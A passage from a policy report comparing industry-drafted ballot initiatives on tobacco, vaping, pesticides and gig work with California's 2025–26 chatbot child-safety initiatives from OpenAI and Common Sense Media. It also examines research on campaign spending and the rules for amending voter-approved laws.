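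| Issue 4, Ohio, 2006 | RJ Reynolds, mostly through a separate corporation | $6.7 million | $2.7 million | 36% | Issue 5, which passed with 58% |
| Question 4, Nevada, 2006 | Gambling companies and bars | $2.4 million | $0.6 million | 48% | Question 5, which passed with 54% |
| Proposition C, San Francisco, 2019 | Juul | At least $4.3 million | Nearly $5 million | 18.2% | The city's ban on e-cigarette sales, which survived |

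### Proposition 188 and California's local smoking bans

By the early 1990s, California's cities and counties were restricting smoking faster than the tobacco companies could stop them. By 1993, local laws guaranteed nearly two-thirds of the state's workers a smoke-free workplace, according to *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000). Campaigners could often beat the industry in city councils, whose members were their neighbours, but the companies had far more influence in the state legislature. In January 1991 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's political arm, adopted the long-term aim of securing a "reasonable statewide smoking law, with preemption", which would override stricter local rules and prevent new ones.

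Internal documents show how the companies meant to do this. In June 1991 the head of the Smokeless Tobacco Council, a trade group, wrote a memo about a conference call with cigarette company representatives. One participant had relayed advice from Willie Brown, the speaker of the state assembly. Brown reportedly thought that pre-emption could pass only as part of a law that had the "appearance" of a comprehensive scheme and looked as much as possible like what anti-smoking groups wanted. The bill that followed collapsed after somebody leaked the memo to health groups and the press. The memo is a second-hand account of Brown's views and concerns a bill, not an initiative, but it is good evidence that the companies discussed how to make a weak law look strong.

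Two years later the legislature considered two rival bills on smoking at work. AB 13 would make most workplaces smoke-free. AB 996, which the tobacco companies supported, would have pre-empted future local rules and let employers allow smoking if their ventilation met a certain standard. Most of the state's building codes already included that standard, so the requirement would have changed little. The assembly passed AB 996 by 42 votes to 34 in June 1993, and a senate committee killed it in August.

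Philip Morris then took essentially the same text to the voters. Nielsen, Merksamer, a law firm with long-standing ties to the tobacco industry, drafted the initiative, and Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions campaigned for it. The backers submitted 607,000 signatures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tobacco Industry Backs California Smoking Bill*. The Secretary of State later criticised the petition drive for possibly misrepresenting what the measure would do.

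Proposition 188 would have banned smoking in public "with significant exceptions", according to the official summary in UC Law SF's *Smoking and Tobacco Products. Local Preemption. Statewide Regulation. Initiative Statute* (1994). Restaurants could have kept smoking sections, and bars would have faced no restrictions. Gaming clubs, bingo halls and racetracks would also have been exempt. The measure would have raised penalties for minors who bought tobacco, but it would also have overridden California's local tobacco ordinances, AB 13 (by then law) and a new state law against selling tobacco to minors. The legislature could have amended the measure only by a two-thirds vote.

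Proposition 188 had been leading before it lost, CancerNetwork reported. Its backers at first relied on direct mail and refused most invitations to debate. In September 1994 a health foundation paid for advertisements that took no position but listed the largest donors on each side. The supporters' list included five tobacco companies, and the opponents' list included the American Cancer Society and the state medical association. The industry then dropped its low-key approach and bought heavy television advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ad War Escalates in Battle Over Proposition 188*. After a complaint to the federal broadcasting regulator, the industry's advertisements also had to name Philip Morris. The tobacco companies outspent their opponents by about 14 to 1 and lost by more than two to one.

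This history suggests that a legislature is not always the safer place to write a rule. Aguinaga and colleagues compared each assembly member's vote on AB 996 with the vote in that member's district on Proposition 188. Of the 76 members who had voted, 41 had supported a text that their constituents later rejected. These 41 had received an average of $29,588 from the tobacco industry, against $6,609 for the 35 who voted as their districts did. The donations may have bought some votes, but companies also give to politicians who already agree with them. The voters of 1994 had also seen a campaign about who was paying, which the public had not seen when the assembly voted. Legislators on the senate committee did, however, stop the bill.

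### Rival measures on one ballot in 2006

Proposition 188 had no competitor on the ballot, but in 2006 health groups in Arizona, Ohio and Nevada proposed strict smoking bans as initiatives, and industry groups responded with milder measures in the same elections. In *Competing initiatives*, Tung, Hendlin and Glantz (2009) studied the three campaigns through public records, media coverage and interviews, and described the rival filings as a new strategy. The strategy was new for tobacco, but California's growers had tried it in 1990.

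Arizona's Proposition 201 banned smoking in nearly all public places and workplaces. Proposition 206 would have allowed smoking in bars and in designated areas of restaurants. It might have given some protection to people in towns without a smoking ordinance, but it would also have overridden stricter local rules, such as those already in force in Tempe. RJ Reynolds, the maker of Camel cigarettes, supplied nearly all the money for Proposition 206 through the Arizona Non-Smoker Protection Committee.

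Ohio's Issue 4 would have exempted bars, restaurants, bowling alleys and bingo halls from its smoking ban and overturned 21 local ordinances, according to *Clean Air Now, But a Hazy Future*. Its backers wrote it as an amendment to the state constitution, which overrides ordinary law. If voters had approved both measures, Issue 4 could therefore have overridden the strict ban in Issue 5 even with fewer votes. It was also easy to confuse SmokeFree Ohio, the campaign for the strict ban, with Smoke Less Ohio, the campaign for the exemptions.

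RJ Reynolds was less visible in Ohio than in Arizona. About $6.4 million of the $6.7 million behind Issue 4 came through Smoke Less Ohio, Inc., a corporation that did not have to disclose its donors. Its spokesman said the "vast majority" of the money came from RJ Reynolds, but, as Bauer notes, nobody could calculate the exact share from public filings.

Nevada fits the pattern less well. Bauer's overview attributes the milder measures in all three states to committees that RJ Reynolds largely sponsored, but the detailed Nevada figures include no direct tobacco money. *Swimming Upstream* attributes Question 4, Nevada's milder measure, to slot route operators, the companies that run gambling machines in other people's bars and shops. Herbst Gaming alone gave more than $1 million to the Smokefree Coalition, the committee behind the measure. Question 4 would have allowed smoking throughout casinos,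 in the gaming areas of other licensed premises, and in bars.

Question 5, the health groups' measure, also exempted casino gaming floors, so Nevada voters were choosing between two compromises. Nevada had the closest results of the three states. The yes votes on its two questions add up to 102 per cent, so at least a few people probably voted for both.

### Juul and a law against youth vaping

In June 2019 San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, banned the sale of any e-cigarette that the federal Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed. The ban was to start in January 2020 and covered every e-cigarette on the market because, according to Ballotpedia's *Contributions for and against San Francisco Proposition C surpass $13 million*, no manufacturer had completed such a review. KQED reported that Juul, which was based in the city, was the main funder of a coalition that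 gathered signatures for an initiative to overturn the ban.

The coalition called the initiative "An Act to Prevent Youth Use of Vapor Products". Its full text, in the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition C* (2019), contains some real restrictions. Shops would have had to keep e-cigarettes behind the counter or in a locked box, scan each customer's identity card, and sell no more than two devices and five packages of nicotine liquid per transaction. Online sellers would have had to verify ages through a third party and follow a monthly limit. Because the limit for shops applied only to each transaction, a customer could have returned the same day to buy more for younger friends.

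Other protections repeated existing law. The initiative prohibited sales to people under 21, but the city and state already did, as the San Francisco Ballot Simplification Committee's *Vapor Products* (2019) explained to voters.

Other provisions mattered more to Juul. The stated intention of section 12 was to "comprehensively authorize and regulate" the sale of e-cigarettes, which would have replaced the ban with permission to sell. Under section 6, no "other provision of law" could have prohibited making them or selling them wholesale or online. The supervisors could have set a reasonable regulatory fee, but only another public vote could have amended the initiative. Under section 14, the title was "for convenience of reference only" and did not define the measure's purpose. Drafters often include such a clause, but it meant that a judge interpreting Proposition C could not have relied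 on the promise in its title.

Opponents believed the measure would also repeal the city's ban on flavoured e-cigarettes. The committee that wrote the plain-language summary did not settle the question, and *San Francisco Ballot Simplification Committee punts on summary of Juul Initiative* (Glantz, 2019) described this as ducking its responsibility. The measure's text never mentions flavours, but the opponents' reading is plausible because a law that "comprehensively" authorises sales could displace an earlier limit on what shops may sell. A court might have read it more narrowly.

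SPUR (2019), an urban policy group, put Juul's contributions at $4.3 million early in the campaign. Opponents had raised nearly $5 million by October, including more than $4 million from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Juul stopped funding the measure on 30 September, during a wave of news about deaths and illnesses linked to vaping. Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition C* explains that it was too late to withdraw the initiative, so it stayed on the ballot without its sponsor's support. The 18 per cent it received is therefore a poor guide to how a fully funded campaign would have done.

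### Pesticides and the use of a losing measure

California environmental groups proposed Proposition 128, known as Big Green, for the November 1990 ballot. Among many other measures, it would have banned 19 farm chemicals linked to cancer or genetic damage and required a review of dozens more. Farm groups responded with Proposition 135, which they called the "Careful" initiative. UC Law SF's *Pesticide Regulation* (1990) lists five proponents of Proposition 135, including the heads of the California Farm Bureau Federation and the Western Growers Association.

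Proposition 135 would have doubled the number of food samples the state tested for pesticide residues and paid for better testing methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growers, Environmentalists Urged to Seek Harmony* (1990). The state could have banned a pesticide only after an advisory panel had comprehensively reviewed the evidence. The farm groups had a respectable argument for that approach. *The California Food Safety Initiatives* (1992), a paper on how the two measures would have affected pesticide makers, points out that Proposition 128 would have banned chemicals whatever their concentration or actual risk.

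The 1990 pesticide initiative would have enlarged the regulatory system while reducing what growers paid for it. UC Law SF's *Pesticide Regulation. Initiative Statute* (1990) contains the official estimate that the state would have lost about $1.5 million a year because the measure abolished some of the fees that industry paid for pesticide regulation. Taxpayers would also have paid about $5.5 million a year for pesticide and food safety programmes, $25 million over five years for pest control research, and about $20 million to collect and dispose of unregistered pesticides.

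Proposition 135 had a narrower conflict clause than the merged chatbot initiative. If Proposition 135 had won more votes than Proposition 128, it would have superseded only that measure's provisions on pesticide enforcement for food, water and worker safety. Both measures failed, with Proposition 135 receiving 30.4 per cent of the vote and Proposition 128 receiving 35.65 per cent (UC Law SF (1990)), so the clause never took effect and growers remained subject to existing law.

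That can be a good result for an industry. According to *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a study of tobacco companies' political activity, the companies most want to defeat a proposed rule and, failing that, to delay or weaken it. By that standard, a counter-initiative can succeed without passing if it persuades enough people that the strict measure is reckless, or confuses them so much that they vote no on everything. Proposition 135 probably didn't make the difference in 1990, however. More than a million voters would have had to change sides for Proposition 128 to pass, and it covered so many subjects that people had plenty of other reasons to oppose it.

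### Recurring devices and the chatbot filings

Several drafting devices appear in more than one of these campaigns, and most of them appear in the California chatbot initiatives too.

| Device | Earlier measures | Chatbot initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Protective title or campaign name | "An Act to Prevent Youth Use of Vapor Products"; Arizona Non-Smoker Protection Committee; Smokefree Coalition | All three texts, including Common Sense Media's own |
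| Restating existing law | Proposition C's ban on sales to under-21s | Most of OpenAI's first draft; far less of the merged text |
| Pre-emption of local rules | Propositions 188 and 206; Issue 4 | Not the main issue, since the dispute was over state law |
| Conflict clause | Propositions 135 and C | All three texts |
| High bar to amendment | Two-thirds of legislators for Proposition 188; a public vote for Proposition C; constitutional status for Issue 4 | Two-thirds of legislators in both of OpenAI's texts; a simple majority in Common Sense Media's |

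Appealing titles and conflict clauses are weak evidence of an industry's intentions. Campaigners also choose appealing titles, and Common Sense Media's initiative had a conflict clause before OpenAI filed anything. A group that believes its measure is better has an honest reason to want it to prevail over a rival.

Restating existing law is more revealing, because it lets a sponsor take credit for protections people already have. OpenAI's December draft did this more thoroughly than Juul's Proposition C. The draft added no duties to SB 243, while Proposition C added identity scans and purchase limits to the existing ban on sales to young people.

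The purpose of the tobacco measures was to pre-empt local rules. Hundreds of local governments had passed rules stricter than the companies would accept, and one state law could override them all. OpenAI instead faced the threat that the legislature would pass a stricter bill within a year or two. A two-thirds threshold for amendments would have helped protect it from such a bill, much as pre-emption helped protect tobacco companies from city councils. *The Policy Dystopia Model* calls this kind of aim "foreclosing the legislative space", meaning that a company makes later regulation harder to start or pass. The threshold in OpenAI's texts was the same as in Proposition 188 and less extreme than the rule in Proposition C, which left the supervisors almost no power to make changes.

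Proposition C, Juul's vaping measure, relied on permits, fines and suspensions. Unlike the merged chatbot initiative, whose limits on lawsuits drew strong criticism, it did not restrict the claims an injured person could bring.

### Joint texts and industry support for strict rules

The best counterexample to these six cases would be an industry-written initiative that voters passed and that made people safer. None of the six became law, so none qualifies. Some bills are better candidates, because industries have sometimes supported strict rules in legislation or even helped bring them about.

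California's AB 13, the smoke-free workplace law that Proposition 188 would have repealed, is the strongest of these examples. Its author, Assembly member Terry Friedman, had proposed a similar bill in 1992 that had little chance of passing. The California Restaurant Association offered its support if the bill pre-empted local ordinances, and Friedman agreed. The association then co-sponsored AB 13 with the American Heart Association, the state's main labour federation and the California Medical Association. According to Glantz and Balbach, this was the first time an important business lobby in Sacramento had backed a tobacco control bill.

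The restaurants supported the smoking ban because they feared compensation claims from employees made ill by secondhand smoke, and because they disliked competing with restaurants in towns with looser rules. A strict statewide rule solved both problems. Restaurants also sold food, not cigarettes, so the ban did not threaten the source of their profits.

Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, a campaign group, opposed the bill because of its pre-emption clause. It argued that local campaigns taught the public about the dangers of smoke, and that the tobacco companies would try to weaken the ban and keep the pre-emption. Friedman added a clause to restore local powers if anyone later weakened the ban, but the legislature's lawyers advised that the clause could not bind future legislators. The group's fear was realistic. Aguinaga and colleagues write that the tobacco industry managed to "hijack"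 the bill in one senate committee before another committee restored it.

AB 13 nevertheless became law and took effect in January 1995, though its rule for bars did not start until 1 January 1998. Glantz had opposed the law because he doubted that the legislature would stand up to the tobacco companies. On the first day of the bar rule, he walked into a bar near San Francisco expecting smoke and was "pleasantly surprised" to find none. One bar is weak evidence of compliance, but his account is more credible because he had opposed the law.

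The closest precedent in form to the January 2026 merger is a Nevada tobacco law, because an advocacy group and the industry it was campaigning against agreed on a single text. In 1991 Nevadans for Non-smokers' Rights, which wanted non-smoking sections in restaurants, reached a compromise with the tobacco industry. The resulting law required such sections in restaurants with 50 or more seats, but it also barred local governments from passing stricter rules on indoor smoking. In 1995 legislators extended the pre-emption to every aspect of tobacco regulation. According to *Swimming Upstream*, health groups tried repeatedly to repeal it and failed until voters approved Question 5 in 2006.

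Both bargains traded pre-emption for protection, and they turned out differently mainly because health groups got more protection from AB 13. It banned smoking in most workplaces, so a stricter local ordinance would have added fairly little. The Nevada law required only a non-smoking section and kept every city at that level for 15 years. A clause that makes a rule hard to improve does more harm when the rule is weak. The same reasoning applies to the two-thirds threshold in the merged chatbot initiative, which is why the dispute over the definition of severe harm mattered so much.

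An industry that has written a weak measure may still support a stronger one on a related subject. In 1990, California's legislature passed an extensive law on the labelling of organic food. The Western Growers Association supported it, although the association's president was a proponent of Proposition 135 that same year. Bob Vice of the Farm Bureau explained that the law was "of some benefit to our members". Philip Morris led the campaign for Proposition 188 in 1994 but stayed out of the fights over smoking bans in 2006. It spent money that year only in states where voters were considering a tobacco tax, and a company official said that the science justified regulating smoking in public places. An industry's stake in a rule seems to predict its behaviour better than its record on other rules does.

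### Why the famous cases may not be typical

Industries seldom write their own safety initiatives. *Tobacco Industry Media Efforts to Defeat State Tobacco Control Ballot Initiatives* counts 42 statewide tobacco measures that went to a vote between 1988 and 2006. Bauer counted 11 measures on smoking and tobacco taxes in 2005 and 2006, of which only three were milder alternatives from an industry. In the other eight, companies that took part campaigned for a no vote, usually with arguments about taxes, personal choice or wasteful spending.

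A company probably writes its own rule mainly when it expects to lose by opposing regulation outright. Bauer suggests that the tobacco companies did so in 2006 because they saw that some limits on public smoking were coming anyway. If so, the six cases are a sample of industries under severe pressure, which had the most to gain from a misleading alternative. OpenAI's first draft fits that description fairly well, as it came six weeks after Common Sense Media's stricter filing. The merged text fits less well, because OpenAI accepted new duties to reach a deal with its main opponent.

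Conflict also makes a case easier to find. When health groups and a tobacco company spend millions of dollars on opposite sides, the fight produces disclosure filings, news coverage and academic studies. A trade association that helps draft a sensible rule produces much less of this evidence if nobody opposes it. The record therefore overstates how often industry drafting goes wrong, though it is impossible to say by how much.

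Much of the research on tobacco also comes from a small group of researchers. Stanton Glantz co-wrote the 1995 report on Proposition 188, *Tobacco War* and the 2009 article on rival initiatives, and he publicly opposed Proposition C. According to the preface to *Tobacco War*, he took part in many of the events it describes. His judgement affects interpretations of what the companies intended, but not the vote counts, spending disclosures or legal texts. For California, the companies' own documents support much of what he and his colleagues concluded.

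Tobacco is also an unusual product because cigarettes harm people who use them exactly as the makers intend, so almost any effective rule reduces sales. A chatbot company can make its product safer for children and still offer it to them. Its interests conflict with theirs on fewer questions, such as whether a chatbot should remember a child's conversations or end a session after an hour. The tobacco precedents are relevant to those questions, but they have little bearing on duties such as a suicide protocol, which a company may be willing to accept because it would lose few customers.

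Voters in the tobacco contests could also easily tell the two sides apart by their backers. The ballot arguments for Proposition 188 came from a tavern and restaurant association, a hotel association and a chamber of commerce, while those against it came from a former US Surgeon General and officers of the heart and lung associations. In 2006 the American Cancer Society was the largest funder of the strict measure in all three states. The merged chatbot initiative would have reversed that signal for many people, because a well-known children's group supported it and no stricter chatbot measure remained for them to choose. The defeat of the earlier measures is therefore weak evidence that voters would have rejected this one, especially since Californians had approved Proposition 22, the gig-work companies' own initiative, in 2020.

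## Whether money and voters decide which initiatives pass

If voters reliably rejected measures that mainly served their sponsors, it would matter much less that a company could write itself a lenient rule and pay to put it on the ballot. Most California initiatives fail, which may seem encouraging. Klaus and colleagues report that sponsors have submitted 2,152 initiatives since the process began. Only 19 per cent gathered enough signatures, and voters passed 35 per cent of those that reached the ballot.

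Most of these initiatives failed before reaching the ballot. The California Secretary of State's *Initiative Totals by Summary Year* lists 1,605 initiatives that had failed to qualify by January 2025, against 256 that voters rejected. A large company can pay for a petition drive, so the signature stage is unlikely to stop it.

California voters also approved a smaller share of initiatives (36 per cent) than of measures from the legislature (69 per cent) between 1910 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Ballot Measures*. The gap might reflect distrust of private sponsors, or it might arise because the legislature's measures have usually won support from both parties before they reach voters.

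Neither figure separates self-serving measures from the rest, and the record would look much the same if voters rejected two-thirds of all measures. The defeat of six industry-written safety measures between 1990 and 2019 more strongly suggests that voters treat self-serving measures differently. If each had faced the normal 65 per cent risk of defeat for a California initiative, the chance of all six losing would have been about one in 13. But only two of the six were statewide California measures, and such cases may not be typical.

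### Research on campaign spending

For decades most researchers believed that money could defeat a ballot measure but could rarely pass one. In the best-known version of this view, published in 1999, the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups could not buy support for measures that promised them a narrow economic benefit, while spending by citizen groups seemed more effective. *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (Stratmann 2005) quotes her rejecting the charge that economic groups could buy such support. Gerber also surveyed 156 interest groups active in ballot campaigns. Many told her they had backed measures mainly to send the legislature a signal, draw attention to a cause or satisfy their members, which would explain why they kept paying for campaigns they might lose.

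Comparing budgets with results can mislead because campaigns choose how much to spend. Suppose a company sponsors two measures. The first would get 60 per cent of the vote without advertising, so the company spends nothing and wins. The second would get 40 per cent, so the company spends $50 million, raises the vote to 48 per cent and loses. A researcher who compares the two will find that the expensive campaign did worse, although the advertising added eight points.

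In *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?*, the economist Thomas Stratmann (2006) tried to get around this by comparing places. He matched television advertising in five media markets with county votes on 18 California initiatives from 2000 to 2004. His method accounts for some measures being more popular everywhere and some counties voting yes more often. He found that advertising moved votes in both directions.

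His comparison does not rule out that a campaign may advertise in a county because voters there like that particular measure more than their usual voting would suggest. Television also accounted for only 38 per cent of the groups' spending.

de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2010), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, a working paper that a law and economics journal published the next year, covered far more measures. They began with 329 California propositions from 1976 to 2004 and reproduced the old result. Each extra $1 million against a measure cut its chance of passing by about 4 percentage points, while money in favour made almost no difference.

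They then dropped the legislature's 192 measures, which attract little money and usually pass, leaving 137 that citizens or interest groups had qualified for the ballot. They also allowed for diminishing returns by using the square root of spending. On that scale, raising spending from $1 million to $4 million helps as much as raising it from $4 million to $9 million.

The last change, meant to deal with strategic spending, replaced each side's actual spending with a prediction based partly on how much particular industries stood to gain or lose. An industry with a lot at stake will raise more money whatever the polls show, so the prediction should leave out spending that responded to a close race.

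Spending in favour now mattered. For a campaign with average spending, another $100,000 in early-1980s dollars raised the chance of passing by about 1.5 percentage points if spent in support, and lowered it by about 1.9 points if spent in opposition. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

The method assumes that an industry's gains affect the result only through the money the industry raises, which bears directly on the screening claim. The assumption is false if voters punish measures for enriching an industry. Supporters' money would then probably look less effective than it is, because the best-funded measures would also be the ones voters resented most. The finding that such money works would therefore still hold, but the study can't show that voters ignore who benefits.

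Early polls on 34 initiatives from 1998 to 2004 support the main finding. Supporters spent about $250,000 more for each percentage point closer the early race was, a pattern that had misled earlier researchers. Most initiatives lost support during the campaign. Support fell by an average of 5 points but stayed above 50 per cent where supporters spent more than twice as much as opponents, while it fell by 11 points, to 40 per cent, where opponents spent more than twice as much as supporters.

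One of these initiatives suggests that voters can't always be trusted to protect the right to sue. Proposition 64, in 2004, limited lawsuits over unfair business practices and promised businesses savings in the millions. Only 21 per cent of voters supported it in the first poll de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, yet it became law.

The results are weaker in some subsets of the data, and in presidential election years neither side's spending had a statistically significant effect, perhaps because national campaigns drowned out the initiative campaigns. The data end in 2004, and only 2 per cent of the initiative campaigns spent $20 million or more, so applying the estimates to a $200 million campaign involves a good deal of guesswork.

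### Propositions 22 and 27

The two best-known recent campaigns are far outside that range. Proposition 22, in 2020, let Uber, Lyft and similar companies treat their drivers as independent contractors, overriding a state law that required them to be employees. Proposition 27, in 2022, would have legalised online sports betting. It shared the ballot with Proposition 26, a measure from Native American tribes that would have allowed in-person sports betting at tribal casinos and racetracks.

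| | Proposition 22 | Proposition 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $204 million for, about $16 million against | Part of $463.4 million raised for and against Propositions 26 and 27 |
| Main opponents | Labour unions | Tribes with casinos |
| Effect of a yes vote | Drivers stay contractors, with some new benefits | A form of gambling becomes legal |
| Result | Passed with 58 per cent | Rejected by a wide margin |

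The figures for Proposition 22 come from the Los Angeles Times' *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020), and the betting total is from Ballotpedia's *Support and opposition campaigns amassed $724.8 million in California for 2022 ballot* (2023).

Proposition 22 looked likely to fail six weeks before the election. A poll by the University of California, Berkeley, found 39 per cent of likely voters in favour and 25 per cent undecided, leaving about 36 per cent against. If nobody with an opinion switched sides, roughly three-quarters of the undecided voters then chose yes, although undecided voters normally move towards no.

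Mark DiCamillo, who ran the poll, gave two explanations. The first was that the companies advertised so heavily that "it was impossible not to get exposed," and their ads even crowded out campaigns for other measures. The second was that a yes vote kept things as they were. Uber and Lyft had threatened to raise prices, cut jobs or leave the state if they lost, which gave cautious voters a reason to vote yes. The companies could also reach drivers and customers through their own apps.

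Proposition 27 faced a strong opponent and sought to change the status quo. One committee against it, funded mainly by tribes and a tribal casino, had reported over $41.1 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California Propositions 26 and 27 become the most expensive ballot measures*. The opposing tribes seem to have cared more about stopping online betting than about passing their own measure, Proposition 26. Jacob Mejia told LAist that his side had done no "meaningful advertising" for it. Both measures failed, and several poll directors complained that the attack advertisements had confused voters and increased opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Propositions 26 and 27, which would have legalized sports gaming, lose big* (2022).

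Voters heard the case against Proposition 27 from a well-funded opponent with its own interests at stake, so its defeat doesn't show that they saw through a self-interested sponsor unaided. A smaller contest that year also suggests that organised opposition matters. Supporters of Proposition 30, a tax on multimillionaires to subsidise electric vehicles, spent $44 million against $26 million and still lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Money for nothing and other tales of how California propositions fared* (2022) linked the defeat to an influential opposition campaign.

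Campaigns spent a record of nearly $1 billion on California's 14 statewide measures in the November 2026 election (Echelman, 2026, *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions*). Opponents of Proposition 40, a one-time tax on billionaires, spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as its supporters, and defeated it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). That result fits both the old research and the new, since under either a measure that faces heavy opposition spending should do badly.

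Proposition 42 is the harder case for the screening claim. It could block future taxes on income and assets, and its backers included Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had spent $102 million against the billionaire tax. *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one to kill* (Hong, 2026) reported on 11 November that voters had passed it, while *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it the same day as leading. Some voters may have agreed with Brin about taxes, so a win for a self-interested sponsor doesn't prove that the money misled anyone.

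Like Proposition 22, the merged chatbot initiative would have faced no rival industry with a reason to pay for the opposition. In a 2001 study with Elizabeth Garrett, Gerber found that spending in favour of a measure can work when nobody spends against it. OpenAI's reported pledge of $10 million was far smaller than Uber's and Lyft's budget, but the advocacy groups on the other side could not have spent as much as the tribes did. However, OpenAI would not have had the advantage of the status quo, because cautious voters would not have needed to vote yes to keep ChatGPT.

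### What Proposition 22's supporters thought they were voting for

The most widely repeated evidence that Proposition 22's campaign misled people is a survey in which 40 per cent of its supporters said their vote was about drivers earning a livable wage. The figure comes from Capitol Weekly's *An early-voting survey of the ballot propositions*, which reports on a poll of people who had already returned their ballots by mail. The poll began on 13 October 2020, and its preliminary results included 23,500 respondents, according to the Los Angeles Times.

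The poll asked people to characterise their vote by choosing one of two reasons or "don't know". Among yes voters, 53 per cent chose ensuring that businesses such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash could continue, and 40 per cent chose ensuring that their "employees can earn livable wages". Among no voters, 13 per cent chose the businesses and 78 per cent chose wages.

Critics soon took the answer as proof of deception. Gig Workers Rising, a drivers' campaign group, said before the election that a "plurality" of yes voters "are being misled", though more yes voters had chosen the other reason. Sorenson, a law student writing for the blog OnLabor, later cited the survey more carefully, alongside the point that the measure reduced the benefits and protections drivers were entitled to.

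The question was about what mattered to people, not what they believed the measure would do. Someone who feared that drivers would lose their work could have chosen the wages answer without misreading the measure. The list also left out flexibility, which the campaign had promoted heavily, so people who voted for that reason had to pick something else.

The sample was also unusual because it consisted of early mail voters, who leaned strongly Democratic and favoured Proposition 22 by only 52 to 48. Many Republicans had yet to vote. If later yes voters cared more than early ones about keeping the companies in business, the 40 per cent figure is too high for yes voters as a whole.

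Even so, the survey is decent evidence that the campaign made the choice unclear to voters. Both sides advertised themselves as supporting drivers. Paul Mitchell, who conducted the poll, said the companies had "co-opted the best message of the no side" by promising new benefits that were weaker than those employees already get under state law. Nicole Moore, who organised drivers against the measure, said people had congratulated her on its passage at least three times in a week, thinking she had won.

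The companies' coalition, Protect Drivers and Services (2022), reported in a January 2022 fact sheet that 59 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of voters with no party preference would vote yes again. This makes widespread regret less likely, but the coalition has an obvious interest in showing that voters were content, and people who misunderstood the measure may never have realised it.

### What a respected co-sponsor adds

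Few voters read the full text of an initiative. Klaus and colleagues write that Californians often look for names they trust among the supporters and opponents, and vote no when in doubt. A company's name can count against its measure. In San Francisco, where 60 per cent voted against Proposition 22, the political scientist Jason McDaniel thought voters had treated it as a referendum on the companies behind it.

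Uber and Lyft therefore had good reason to put other groups' names on their campaign. In its own report, the campaign credited a "transcendent coalition" that included the California branch of the civil rights group NAACP and the state's Hispanic, Black and Asian American chambers of commerce. Opponents pointed out that the campaign had paid $85,000 to a public affairs firm run by the NAACP branch's president. The Bold Italic, a San Francisco magazine, also reported mailers from made-up progressive organisations.

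The measure won in many Black and Latino neighbourhoods around Los Angeles, including Inglewood, Compton and East Los Angeles. Endorsements may have helped, but so may the votes of app drivers and people who knew them. Union leaders' clear opposition appears to have had surprisingly little effect, as only 51 per cent of union households told DiCamillo's pollsters that they would vote no. Neither result separates the effect of an endorsement from everything else voters saw.

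A co-sponsor is more valuable than an endorser in one way, because voters may assume that it helped shape the text. But how well its name guides voters depends on why it agreed to co-sponsor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter thinks a chatbot measure is equally likely to be sound or weak, and that companies back 20 per cent of the sound measures that would bind them and 60 per cent of the weak ones. Learning that OpenAI supports the measure should then lower the voter's estimate of the chance that it is sound from 50 per cent to 25.

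Support from a children's group that backs 80 per cent of sound measures and 20 per cent of weak ones then lifts the estimate to 57 per cent. If the group is under pressure from a rival filing and would accept 60 per cent of weak measures to avoid a fight, its support should lift the estimate only to 31 per cent. A voter who recognises Common Sense Media's name but has never heard of OpenAI's December draft would probably make the first calculation when the second was closer to the truth.

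Pollsters could have tested this by describing the merged text to three groups of voters, naming OpenAI as a backer to the first group, Common Sense Media to the second, and both to the third. The polls that Jim Steyer cited in January measured support for stronger protections, not the effect of naming the backers. In a real campaign, voters would also have received conflicting cues, because Fairplay and other child-safety groups had promised to oppose the measure. Voters who noticed respected children's groups on both sides might well have defaulted to voting no, but the opponents would have needed money to make voters aware of the disagreement.

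## How hard it is to amend a law that voters approved

A majority of California legislators can correct a mistake in an ordinary law the following year. But under Article II, section 10 of the state constitution, they can change a law passed by initiative only with the voters' consent, unless the initiative itself lets the legislature act alone. The person who drafts an initiative therefore decides how freely legislators can later amend it, and can set conditions such as a two-thirds vote.

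In *People v. Kelly* (2010), a case about medical marijuana, the California Supreme Court compared this rule with those of the other 20 states that allow initiative statutes.

| Rule for legislators | States |
|---|---|
| No special limit | 12 states, including Colorado, Ohio and Oregon |
| Amendment at any time, but no repeal for two years | Alaska, Wyoming |
| No amendment or repeal for three years | Nevada |
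| Two-thirds vote to amend at first, then a simple majority | Washington (two years), North Dakota (seven years) |
| Permanent supermajority | Arkansas (two-thirds), Michigan (three-quarters), Arizona (three-quarters, and the change must further the initiative's purposes) |
| Voters' consent, unless the initiative waives it | California |

The survey is 16 years old and seems to have misclassified Nebraska, which the court counted among the 12 even though its constitution requires a two-thirds vote. But California was clearly the outlier. In Ohio or Oregon, OpenAI would have gained much less from passing its own chatbot measure, because legislators could have amended it by a simple majority.

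California's default is so strict that even a very high vote threshold for amendments is a concession to the legislature. CalMatters made this point in 2020 about Proposition 22, the gig-work companies' initiative, which legislators could amend by a seven-eighths vote. The law professor Mary-Beth Moylan explained that experienced sponsors allow amendments because they know they may have overlooked something, and another ballot campaign would be expensive.

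California's Assembly has 80 members and its Senate has 40. The thresholds apply to the full membership, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

| Threshold | Assembly votes needed | Senate votes needed | Fewest members who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 41 | 21 | 40 in the Assembly or 20 in the Senate |
| Two-thirds | 54 | 27 | 27 in the Assembly or 14 in the Senate |
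| Four-fifths | 64 | 32 | 17 in the Assembly or 9 in the Senate |
| Seven-eighths | 70 | 35 | 11 in the Assembly or 6 in the Senate |

Under the two-thirds clause in OpenAI's texts, 14 senators could have blocked a change that the other 26 wanted. But Democrats held 60 seats in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate after the 2024 elections, so a united party could have amended the measure without any Republican votes. If seven Democrats in the Assembly or four in the Senate had refused, the amendment would have needed Republican support.

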